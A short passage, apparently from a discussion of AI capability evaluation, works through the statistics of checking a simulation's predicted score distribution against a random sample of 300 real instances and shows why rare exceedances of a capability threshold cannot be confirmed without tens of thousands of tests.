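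A small random sample of real instances can test the simulation's results directly. Suppose the capability threshold is a score of 90, and the simulation predicts that 5% of instances score above 60 and 0.01% above 90. The assessor runs the same test on 300 real instances in protected hardware. If 30 of them score above 60, the 95% interval for the true share is roughly 7% to 14%. The simulation is then wrong about ordinary instances, and its forecast above 90 can't be trusted either. If 15 score above 60, the interval is about 3% to 8%, which agrees with the prediction but leaves the forecast above 90 almost untested. Confirming that no more than 0.01% of instances score above 90 would take about 30,000 tests of real instances with no score above 90, and an assessor who could run that many wouldn't need the simulation to set that bound.
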